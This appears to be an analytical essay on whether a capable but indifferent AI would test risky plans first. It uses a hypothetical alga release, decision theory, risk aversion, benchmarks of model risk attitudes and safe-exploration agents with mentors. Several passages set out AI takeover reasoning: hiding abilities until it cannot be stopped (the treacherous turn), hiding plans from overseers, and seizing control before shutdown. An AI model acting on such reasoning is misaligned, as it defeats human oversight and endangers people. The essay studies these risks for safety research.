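The January 2025 essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* does argue from error. It points to an incompetence gap between what a system attempts and what it can reliably do. The carbon programme may be able to make and spread a new alga long before it can predict what the alga will do in a sea. The fishery might then die even if the programme's objective is exactly what the public wants.

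The strongest objection is that the system can partly choose the size of the gap. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry between 80 and 120 tonnes can build it for 300. Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a superintelligence would "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty". The system could also practise on small cases first. Practice takes time, which the book's website acknowledges in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Its example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the same site, suggests that physical experiments would still not slow a superintelligence much overall. Kraus is less sure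 of this for systems only moderately above human level.

The objection is good for bridges and molecular machines, because their builder can choose stronger parts and discard failed prototypes. It is weaker for the alga, because nobody can make the sea more robust, and if the seabed takes five years to respond, nearly all of the time needed for a test is spent waiting. Safety margins also cover only the uncertainty that the system has estimated. If none of its models includes an oxygen-starved state, a margin three times the expected error may still be far too small.

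The incompetence gap therefore makes some serious mistakes likely, but not necessarily catastrophic ones. A mistake becomes catastrophic only if it spreads or becomes irreversible before anyone contains it. This is most likely where a system can act on a large scale and its failures appear late. The people in charge can also widen the gap by giving a cautious system a task beyond its ability or a deadline that leaves no time for trials.

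A more radical argument, associated with Forrest Landry, holds that no AI system can control how all its side effects spread through the world and return to affect it, and that in the long run some of those effects will be lethal to people. Supporters argue that a system has to describe the world in simplified terms, as when it treats a wheel as a perfect circle, and that some of the features it leaves out will eventually matter. They say adding a control system doesn't remove the problem, because the controller also needs a model and its own parts have side effects. They also cite a mathematical result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, and they take remaining safe to be one such property.

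Supporters also make an evolutionary argument. Machines need different conditions from living bodies, and changes that help machines persist will tend to accumulate, whether or not any system intends them, so the surroundings would drift towards what suits machines. Supporters think this would happen even if the first superintelligence sincerely cared about people, because their argument relies on errors that no amount of care can prevent rather than on rashness.

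The mathematical step is the weakest. A result about every possible program doesn't prevent engineers from building one whose behaviour they can verify. No general method can tell for every program whether it will stop, but a program that counts to ten and exits clearly will. Supporters answer that a system that keeps learning can't be one of these simple cases. But its designers could still limit what it can do, however much it learns, and verify those limits. For example, they might let the carbon programme recommend a release while a simple lock keeps the valve shut.

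A second objection is that the argument compares the system with perfection. People can't predict all the side effects of their actions either, and a well-disposed superintelligence might prevent disasters that people would not. One critic gives the example of a system that helps humanity for 20 years and then destroys itself. It would need to stay safe only for those 20 years, and a proof that control eventually fails doesn't show how soon. Supporters reply that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any person and its mistakes correspondingly larger. This is a fair reason for concern, but it replaces the impossibility claim with a question about how often the system would err and how badly, which the general argument doesn't answer.

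The same critic proposes independent monitors that vote on whether the system has malfunctioned. If each of five monitors misses a fault one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, a majority will miss it less than once in a hundred times. But if all five rely on the same incomplete model of the sea, they may all miss the same fault. Landry's argument is most persuasive when restated as a warning about such shared blind spots. A system that cares about people could respond by staying small, using varied monitors and limiting how long it runs. An indifferent system would have reason to watch only for side effects that threaten itself.

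The table compares the arguments, with separate entries for the two main readings of Russell's example.

| Argument | Does it need rashness? | What would a careful but indifferent system do instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's treacherous turn | No. Rashness would expose the system early. | Cooperate until nobody can stop it, then pursue its objective. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | No. The forecast relies on competence. | Hide its abilities, keep the workers it needs, and expand once it can replace them. |
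| Russell's ocean, read as indifference | No. | Test the catalyst's effect on acidity, then release it. |
| Russell's ocean, read as ignorance | Yes. | Find the loss of oxygen in a trial, then go ahead unless its objective needs the oxygen. |
| The incompetence gap | Mostly. Trials and margins can still miss an unrecognised danger. | Practise on small cases and attempt the large project when it expects to succeed. |
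| Landry's limits of control | No, but it needs errors that care cannot prevent. | Correct side effects that threaten its own machinery and ignore those that harm only people. |

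## When does a rational agent wait, test first or act at once?

A careful but indifferent system tests its plans only as far as testing serves its objective. That depends on the resources a test would use, what the system could lose by skipping it, and what might happen while the system waits. Decision theory gives a way to compare these.

Suppose the carbon programme gains 100 units of whatever its objective measures if it releases the alga and the sea stays healthy, and loses 500 if the sea runs out of oxygen. It puts the chance of a healthy sea at 0.9. Leaving the sea alone is worth 0. Releasing the alga now is worth

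0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

This is the release's expected utility, the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A programme that had to decide today would release the alga, because 40 is more than 0. But suppose a basin trial costs 5 and reveals for certain what the sea would do. The programme would go ahead after a good result and leave the sea alone after a bad one, so testing first is worth

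0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85

The trial's result alone is worth 50, because one time in ten it prevents a loss of 500. The programme should pay for the trial if it costs less than 50.

### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The proof compares two quantities:

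deciding now = the highest value, over all acts, of Σ P(answer) × U(act, given that answer)

learning first = Σ P(answer) × the highest value, over all acts, of U(act, given that answer)

An agent that tests before acting can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of one act to cover them all. It can also ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so its expected payoff is at least as high as if it had acted at once, and higher whenever some possible result would change its choice. This comparison leaves out any losses from waiting or from the test itself.

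The proof requires that the information be free in every sense, including time, and that looking not change the things that decide whether the acts succeed. The agent must have precise probabilities, revise them by the standard rules, and expect to choose well afterwards by the same objective. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for them. This matters for the alga, because an agent that is honest about its ignorance may well give the chance of collapse as a range, such as 5 to 30 per cent.

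The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what his proof presupposes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes, for a different purpose, a case in which an agent does better by paying to stay ignorant. The agent, a superintelligence called Sia, wants only paperclips. Yesterday a flawless predictor predicted whether she would hand over one paperclip at the end of the game, and gave her 100 if it predicted that she would. If Sia learns the prediction, she will have no reason to hand over a paperclip, and the predictor, having foreseen this, will have given her none. If she pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning it, then on the theory of choice Gallow assumes, she will hand over one at the end, because doing so is good evidence that she received the 100. She ends with 9 paperclips instead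 of none.

Sia's trouble comes from facing someone who has predicted how she will react to what she learns. A sea makes no such predictions, so Good's theorem is more reliable for physical systems than for dealings with rivals and overseers who watch what the agent investigates. Gallow notes that an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it would also avoid Sia's trouble.

### Choices that nobody can undo

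Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a stretch of wild land. Nobody can restore the land afterwards, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If the planner expects to learn more later, keeping the land wild has an extra value, even for a planner with no dislike of risk. Economists call this quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as its three requirements.

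All three are present in the alga case. The gamble is worth 40 this year or next if the calculation ignores what the programme will learn. Deciding after the answer arrives is worth 90, before subtracting the cost of the trial. The difference of 50 is the quasi-option value, which here equals the value of the information. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that the two are distinct in general, but that the value of information in the whole decision is a lower limit on quasi-option value. This is because a planner who would develop the land at once gains nothing from information that arrives later, however much it would have helped a planner who waited.

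Releasing the alga at once would be the better choice if the release were reversible. If the programme could recall the alga at the first sign of trouble and lose only 20, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, slightly more than the 85 from testing first. The release would itself serve as a test, with a smaller expected loss than testing first. If the programme had no way to learn more about the alga, waiting would only postpone the same gamble.

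Hanemann also found that some of the conclusions need changing when the planner can choose any amount of development instead of all or nothing. Such a planner might develop a tenth of the land and see what happens. A partial trial like this is hard to run with an organism that multiplies, because a few litres that take hold in the open sea may grow into a full release.

Waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose the sea is already losing its shellfish, and 50 units that an immediate release would save would be lost during the trial. Testing first is then worth only 35, less than the 40 from acting now. Learning would still be worth 50 to a programme that waited, but that isn't enough to make up for the delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) draws the same distinction between the value of learning, which quasi-option value measures, and the net value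 of waiting, which a related measure from investment theory captures. An agent that considered only the value of learning would wait too often.

### When the test stops being worthwhile

The table changes one thing at a time in the original example. The last column gives the point at which the programme should skip the trial, with everything else as in the first row.

| What changes | Release now | Test first | When the trial stops paying |
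|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 85 | It costs more than 50 |
| The programme puts the chance of collapse at 0.5 per cent | 97 | 94.5 | The estimate is below 1 per cent |
| The objective counts a collapse as no loss | 90 | 85 | A collapse counts for less than 50 |
| There is a 60 per cent chance that someone stops or forestalls the programme during the trial | 40 | 31 | That chance exceeds one half |

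The programme in the second row reasons correctly from a bad estimate. If the true chance of collapse is 10 per cent, it has passed up a trial worth ten times its cost, and nothing in its calculation shows this. Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only as measured by the agent's own probabilities. It can't protect the agent from dangers it considers almost impossible, and a search through many plans may favour those whose dangers the agent has underestimated.

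A system that widens its estimates to allow for surprises needn't widen them much to justify the trial, because even a 2 per cent chance of collapse would be enough. Testing first would still be worth 45 if the trial caught only one collapse in five and raised no false alarms. This assumes that the trial itself does no damage.

The programme in the third row is indifferent, so no result from the trial would change its choice. An agent with a partly indifferent objective can also have reason to skip the trial. Suppose the people on the shore would lose 500, but the objective gives their loss less than a tenth of its full weight. By that objective, the trial would lose more than it saves. An agent could therefore care about people to some extent and still have no reason to run a test that any of them would have demanded.

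In the last row, the programme knows the danger and counts the loss in full, but its situation still leads it to release the alga untested. The argument that intelligence brings caution therefore depends on assuming that the agent can wait without losing too much.

### Would an agent with unknown goals prefer caution?

Because so much depends on the objective, it would help to know what agents tend to do regardless of their goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies this by drawing Sia's desires at random. Each possible outcome gets a score, with all outcomes equally likely to score well and their scores independent of one another. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

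With two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, a bias appears. An act that could lead to many outcomes has an expected score that averages many independent desires, so it usually lands near the middle. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to be either very good or very bad by Sia's lights, and only the best act matters to her choice. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected score is proportional to

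√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

This is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. Gallow concludes that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, but the lean can be slight. In his illustration with three acts, the most predictable has about a 38 per cent chance of being chosen and the least predictable about 29 per cent. In any choice among three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

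This bias supports caution only weakly, because it favours predictable results whether or not they are safe. Leaving the sea alone may be more predictable than releasing the alga, but sterilising the sea might be more predictable still. The bias also disappears when the only options are to release the alga or to leave the sea alone.

Gallow finds a second bias, towards acts that leave Sia more choices later. This bias fits the basin trial better, since the programme can still go ahead or be dropped afterwards. But an act that opens up more choices also tends to make the future less predictable, so the two biases can work against each other. Both results also assume that Sia's desires are drawn at random. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it. For an agent whose objective is known, the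 table above is the better guide.

### How much does delay cost a patient agent?

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* gives a different reason to wait. Bostrom estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could support so many people that each second of delay in settling space forgoes more than 10¹⁴ potential lives. He argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should still put safety far ahead of speed, because the stars will last for billions of years, while any delay that people can affect is a matter of years or decades. If a future of a billion years is at stake, cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

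Bostrom was writing about what people ought to do, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that values distant years as much as near ones. If the carbon programme valued each of the next billion years equally, it would lose five billionths of the total value by running a five-year trial first. Almost any reduction in the risk of permanent failure would justify the delay.

The argument for testing first can fail if the agent discounts the future, meaning that it gives later results less weight. Suppose the trial takes five years and a release has immediate results. Testing first then beats acting now only if the agent discounts by less than about 15 per cent a year. An agent that values speed for its own sake, or whose task has a deadline, may discount by more than that.

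It also fails if the agent's position is insecure. A 13 per cent chance each year that someone stops the programme gives a chance of slightly more than one half over five years, enough to make the agent act at once. Caring as much about distant results as near ones doesn't change this, because an agent that loses control next year may lose the distant results too. A cautious agent in Bostrom's sense has to compare the risk of failure with the risk of losing its chance to act. A year of testing that makes failure two percentage points less likely isn't worth a three-point chance of losing the opportunity.

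### Rivals and overseers

Rivals can create this insecurity for each other. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a simple game in which two players each decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A player who begins gains 1 and imposes an expected loss of r on both players. If both begin, each ends with 1 − 2r.

When r is 3/4, each player does better by beginning, whatever the other does, because the benefit of 1 exceeds the added risk. Both therefore begin, and each ends with −0.5, although both would have had 0 by holding back. When r is 1/4, both gain from beginning. When r is 3/2, neither has a reason to begin, provided that the second player's start adds as much danger as the first. If it adds none, a player who expects the other to begin would lose 0.5 by beginning too and 1.5 by holding back. Two agents that both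 think the risk is too high can then both begin because each expects the other to.

Neither player in this game can run a test, but adding a rival to the alga example shows how competition affects the decision to test. Suppose a second programme may release its own untested alga into the same sea during the trial. If the first programme counts the rival's results exactly as its own, it should test unless the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to act. If it gets neither benefit nor harm from the rival's release, the limit is 50 per cent. If it shares the damage but not the benefit, the limit drops to about 32 per cent. A rival with separate interests gives an agent the most reason to skip the test when both would suffer the damage, as they usually would with a shared sea or atmosphere.

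People who might switch the system off create a similar problem. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI system that can stay peaceful or seize control, and human authorities that can trust it or strike first. Each side's fear of an attack gives it a reason to attack, though the model also allows a peaceful outcome. According to the paper, a system with no net preference between peace and confrontation might still attempt a takeover because it gains nothing by delaying. This is doubtful, because a system unsure whether its takeover would work may learn something useful by waiting. In the alga example, what the system could learn about the sea by waiting was worth 50.

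The system could also try to reduce the chance of interruption. It might hide its plans and go on testing, as the patient systems in Bostrom's treacherous turn do, or make a deal with its overseers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that have the wrong goals but are built too early to have a good chance of taking over. Their developers will build more capable systems later, so waiting may only weaken their position. Instead of waiting or attempting a takeover, they could accept compensation now for helping to make those later systems safe. The main difficulty is giving them a reason to believe people will pay.

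An agent that expects to be replaced will not necessarily rush. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent need not resist a change to its objective, though it could still hurry to finish what its present objective favours before the change.

### The shape of the utility function

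All the calculations so far assume a risk-neutral agent, which treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 as equal to a certain loss of 50. A risk-averse agent minds the gamble more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends a particular form of it called constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38 (the gamble's certainty equivalent), so it would rather take a certain $40.

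If the carbon programme had this attitude to its own units, an untested release would be as bad as a guaranteed loss of about 272 units, and testing first would be worth about 79. The chance of interruption would no longer lead it to release without testing. If that chance were above about 91 per cent, it would give up on the trial and leave the sea alone.

A bounded utility function limits how much a good or bad outcome can count. The function above has a ceiling of 1, so no prize, however large, can justify a poor chance of winning it. It has no floor, so large losses count heavily. With a floor, they would count for less. If the programme's objective treated every loss beyond 50 as equally bad, a dead sea would count as a loss of 50 and the trial would only just be worth running. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down tomorrow is in a similar position, because it has little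 left to lose.

Risk aversion also doesn't always favour inaction. In an example from Forethought, a risk-averse AI that values only human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny chance of an even worse fate. Similarly, a strongly risk-averse programme might release the alga untested if the sea already seemed at risk of something worse.

### A safe bargain or a gamble for control?

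Thornley and MacAskill propose risk aversion as a second line of defence, in case an AI system ends up with the wrong goals. They imagine one that wants paperclips and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral in resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If it has the function above with α at 0.01, a successful takeover is worth at most 1 to it and the attempt at most 0.5. Suppose it puts the chance of people keeping their promise at only 51 per cent. It accepts a payment of x dollars when

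0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true from about $394 upwards. Spread out as a wage, this comes to about 10 cents a day. With α ten thousand times smaller, the price rises to $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for the work of a superintelligence.

More risk aversion isn't always better. Forethought notes that an AI with a much higher α would rather steal for a 99 per cent chance of $10 than work for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

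The bargain works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful system might be nearly certain of winning, and that no offer would then deter it. Their proposal is therefore mainly about earlier, weaker systems, which could help make later ones safe. It gives much less reassurance about a superintelligence that could already take control. Another objection is that some useful work, such as arranging a worldwide slowdown in AI development, may need an agent willing to take large risks for a good cause.

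In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to avoid risk in gambles with small stakes would also avoid it when the stakes were astronomical. Before training, the models chose the safe, cooperative option 2.45 per cent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to between 65 and 67 per cent. The models still didn't choose the safe option about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues say this is not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

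Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models by describing risk aversion as part of their character, without using menus of numbered gambles. On new versions of the test, such as a decision inside a longer piece of work or one made through a software tool, their best versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original menus. The method gave no such advantage on two Gemma models, one of which became too cautious on every item designed to detect overcaution. The training also increased the preference for immediate reward in all four models. Impatience can lead an agent to skip a test, so the same training could make an agent more averse to risk but also more likely to act without testing first.

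### Risk attitudes in current language models

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, more risk-averse than human participants in lottery games. Newer models have mostly moved towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which is as close to the risk-neutral value of 10 as the test could measure.

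Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models answer more consistently because they calculate the expected value and follow it. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose answers also shifted more with the wording. In one realistic scenario, an AI system could either make 14% of decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80% or 10%. Opus 5 chose the certain 14%, writing in its explanation that "my errors are not always ones I can detect from the inside". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise and took the gamble, even when the certain option was 34%. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice.

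The discount for risk also grew with the stakes. When the average prize rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount rose from about 5 per cent to about 15 per cent for Opus 5, and from zero to about 8 per cent for GPT-5.6. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that models will be reckless when the most is at stake. It also means that a test with small sums won't show how a model treats large ones.

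We can infer only a limited amount from this about a system in charge of a sea. All the gambles had even odds, while the danger from the alga is a fairly small chance of a very large loss. A model may also gamble either because it underestimates a risk or because it accepts one. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates the two by measuring how a model's decisions depend on its own prior estimate of the risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, warn that a cautious answer need not come from the mechanisms behind human caution. They tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet that people will usually pay only a small sum to play, although its expected payoff is infinite.

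A more important gap is that the models in the token lotteries could not find out more before choosing. A risk-neutral agent in the alga example still runs the trial, so risk neutrality in a lottery doesn't show that a model would act rashly. An experiment closer to that example would offer a model a test at a price and record the most it would pay. With the numbers used here, a risk-neutral model should pay up to 50, and one with Forethought's level of risk aversion up to about 84.

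## Can an agent learn about a dangerous system without being ruined by it?

The basin trial was a safe way to learn, because nothing that happened in the basin could harm the sea. Often, though, an agent can find out what an action does only by taking it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies this situation. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Since it doesn't know at first which actions bring the most reward, it has to try some whose results it can't predict.

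Exploration means acting in order to learn, despite some immediate loss or risk. The danger is that the agent may enter a trap, a state from which it cannot return to good outcomes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can only guess, however intelligent it is, so any guarantee of good results needs a further assumption.

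### Guarantees for mistakes that can be undone

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would have under a reference policy, usually the best one. Most guarantees in the field are that average regret per step falls towards zero as the agent keeps running. If the agent loses 1,000 units of reward to a mistake and then recovers, the mistake adds only a thousandth of a unit to the average over a million steps. But if it falls into a trap and loses one unit on every later step, the average stays near one however long it runs. The standard algorithms essentially try everything, so their proofs require the assumption that no single attempt does lasting damage.

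Some proofs assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt. Others assume ergodicity, which here means that the agent can get from any state to any other. In the simplest problems, it is enough to assume a limit on the size of each loss. These assumptions suit a program learning a board game, since it can set up the pieces again, but they don't suit an agent intervening in the sea, which can't be reset.

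We can also judge an agent only by how well it acts from its current state onward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use such a standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They note the awkward consequence that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" state counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

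### The price of guaranteed success

Even this lenient standard turns out to be dangerous to meet. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that must eventually behave optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Write V(π, ν, h) for the value of policy π in environment ν after history h, meaning its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(ν, h) for the value of the best policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, as the history grows,

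V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) → 0 with probability 1, for every computable environment ν

The theorem also relies on an assumption about the actual environment, called No Heaven, that the value available to the agent does not come arbitrarily close to 1. This means the agent can never expect near-maximal rewards forever, although single rewards can still reach the maximum any number of times.

Suppose the carbon programme has such a guarantee, and that after pouring a litre of the alga into the open sea nine times, it never does so again, though it keeps having the chance. A second environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth litre, then gives the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the guarantee covers it too. Because the programme never pours the tenth litre, its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second, pouring would be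 worth 1, while the programme's own policy stays below 1 by a margin that does not shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, and induction extends it to plans with many steps. So the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

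The rest of the proof is short. Let E be any event, and suppose that one of these plans has at least a probability ε of causing E each time. After n separate attempts,

probability that E has not happened ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 per cent, this falls below 1 per cent after 459 attempts and keeps falling towards zero. So with probability 1, either E happens or the agent stops having recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed chance of success.

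If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They argue that an agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of ability if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself. The label is questionable, because it would also apply to an agent that had protected itself unusually well. E can be any other event too, including the death of the sea. An agent with this guarantee would eventually kill the sea or lose the power to do so, perhaps because another experiment had destroyed the agent first.

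A similar result holds for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the gap in value disappears on average. A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking fraction of its time.

### An agent that stops exploring

The theorem applies to agents that must eventually succeed in every computable environment, however contrived. An agent can be extremely capable without that guarantee, so none of this shows that capable agents are reckless. The theorem also doesn't establish when the fatal experiment would happen. An agent that explored more and more rarely might run for a very long time before trying it.

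Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is the best-known example of a capable agent without the guarantee. AIXI considers every computable world-model, initially gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as evidence arrives, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It explores when it expects the information to be worth more than the loss. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

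Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two buttons. One always pays a half. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will never pay. The agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times that of the step before. At the start, it puts the chance that the second button already pays at a quarter. Trying the button once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth

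0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent should explore. If it presses the second button at step 100 and still gets nothing, it puts the chance that the button never pays at 102 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. It should press the safe button from then on, even though the second button may begin to pay at step 200.

Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test the idea, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

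However, AIXI may stop exploring too late. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that AIXI's initial weights determine whether it avoids traps or heads into them. If those weights made an oxygen-starved sea seem almost impossible, AIXI could release the alga on its first day. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so a real system would also make approximation errors.

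### An agent that assumes the worst

If exploring is dangerous and AIXI's caution depends on its initial beliefs, a designer might build caution into how the agent chooses actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent, which chooses the action with the best worst case across a set of plausible world-models.

The agent starts with a very large set of world-models, each with some probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number β, between 0 and 1, which sets its pessimism. For every policy, it works out the expected reward under each of these models and keeps only the lowest figure. It then prefers the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

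chosen policy = the π that maximises [the minimum of V(π, ν, h) over the selected models ν]

Suppose the carbon programme gives a probability of 80 per cent to a model in which grazers control the alga, 15 per cent to one in which the oxygen runs out, and 5 per cent to one in which a bacterium makes a toxin. Releasing the alga is worth 0.9 in the first model and nothing in the others, while leaving the sea alone is worth 0.5 in all of them. An agent that maximises its expected reward releases the alga, because 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, which is more than 0.5. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers the grazer and oxygen models, finds that the worst case for a release is zero, and leaves the sea alone. With β at 0.75, it considers only the grazer model and releases the alga.

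A very pessimistic agent would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a human or known-safe policy that it can ask to decide. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what the mentor's policy would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor decides. The mentor also decides whenever every policy available to the agent has a worst-case value of zero.

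Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, and that the chance of the agent asking the mentor falls towards zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of a half, and the agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time.

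Their safety result covers events that have never happened before. For any such event E, consider a twin of the true world-model that makes identical predictions until E happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers. Any policy that would cause E immediately then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. In symbols,

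probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know what it is. But E has to be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect with the computing time and memory that the designers allow them.

This addresses one kind of overconfidence, because the agent treats a lack of precedent as a reason for suspicion. It can also restrain some indifferent systems. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), the Alignment Forum post that introduced the agent, describes an agent in Oxford with two hypotheses about its reward. The reward may depend on whether the operators are satisfied, or only on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis might seize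 control to press the keys itself. A pessimistic agent that still considers the other hypothesis would expect a takeover to earn little reward in the worst case, because it would leave the operators dissatisfied.

### What pessimism costs

If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The agent would then have to plan against almost everything it could imagine. In the forum post, michaelcohen says the agent is "definitely not tractable" and that, if it is pessimistic enough to be safe, it might never become much better than a human. In a comment there, Rohin Shah doubts that any method can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to compete with other AI techniques if it ignores what people value.

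The proof also assumes that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one. This is a mild assumption for the ideal agent, because its set can include every world that a computer could simulate. But a practical version might compare only a few hundred models of the sea. If none of them includes the bacterium, the agent's worst case won't include it either, so pessimism doesn't protect against ignorance that the agent doesn't recognise.

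Slow harm is harder to cover than immediate harm. The theorem applies to actions that cause E at once, but the alga would kill the sea a year later. The designers can define E as "taking an action that will probably kill the sea eventually", and the theorem covers that event too if the world-models can detect it. This requires predicting what will happen to the sea, which takes much more computation than detecting that the fish have died.

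The agent is also as reluctant to set good precedents as bad ones. If no one had ever revived a dying sea, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to try.

*Golden Handcuffs* removes some of these difficulties. Ebtekar and Cohen keep the actual rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and possibly a great deal to lose. It can therefore maximise expected reward without a separate search for the worst case. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a sufficiently simple event that a program can check for ever happens, it first happens while a mentor is in control.

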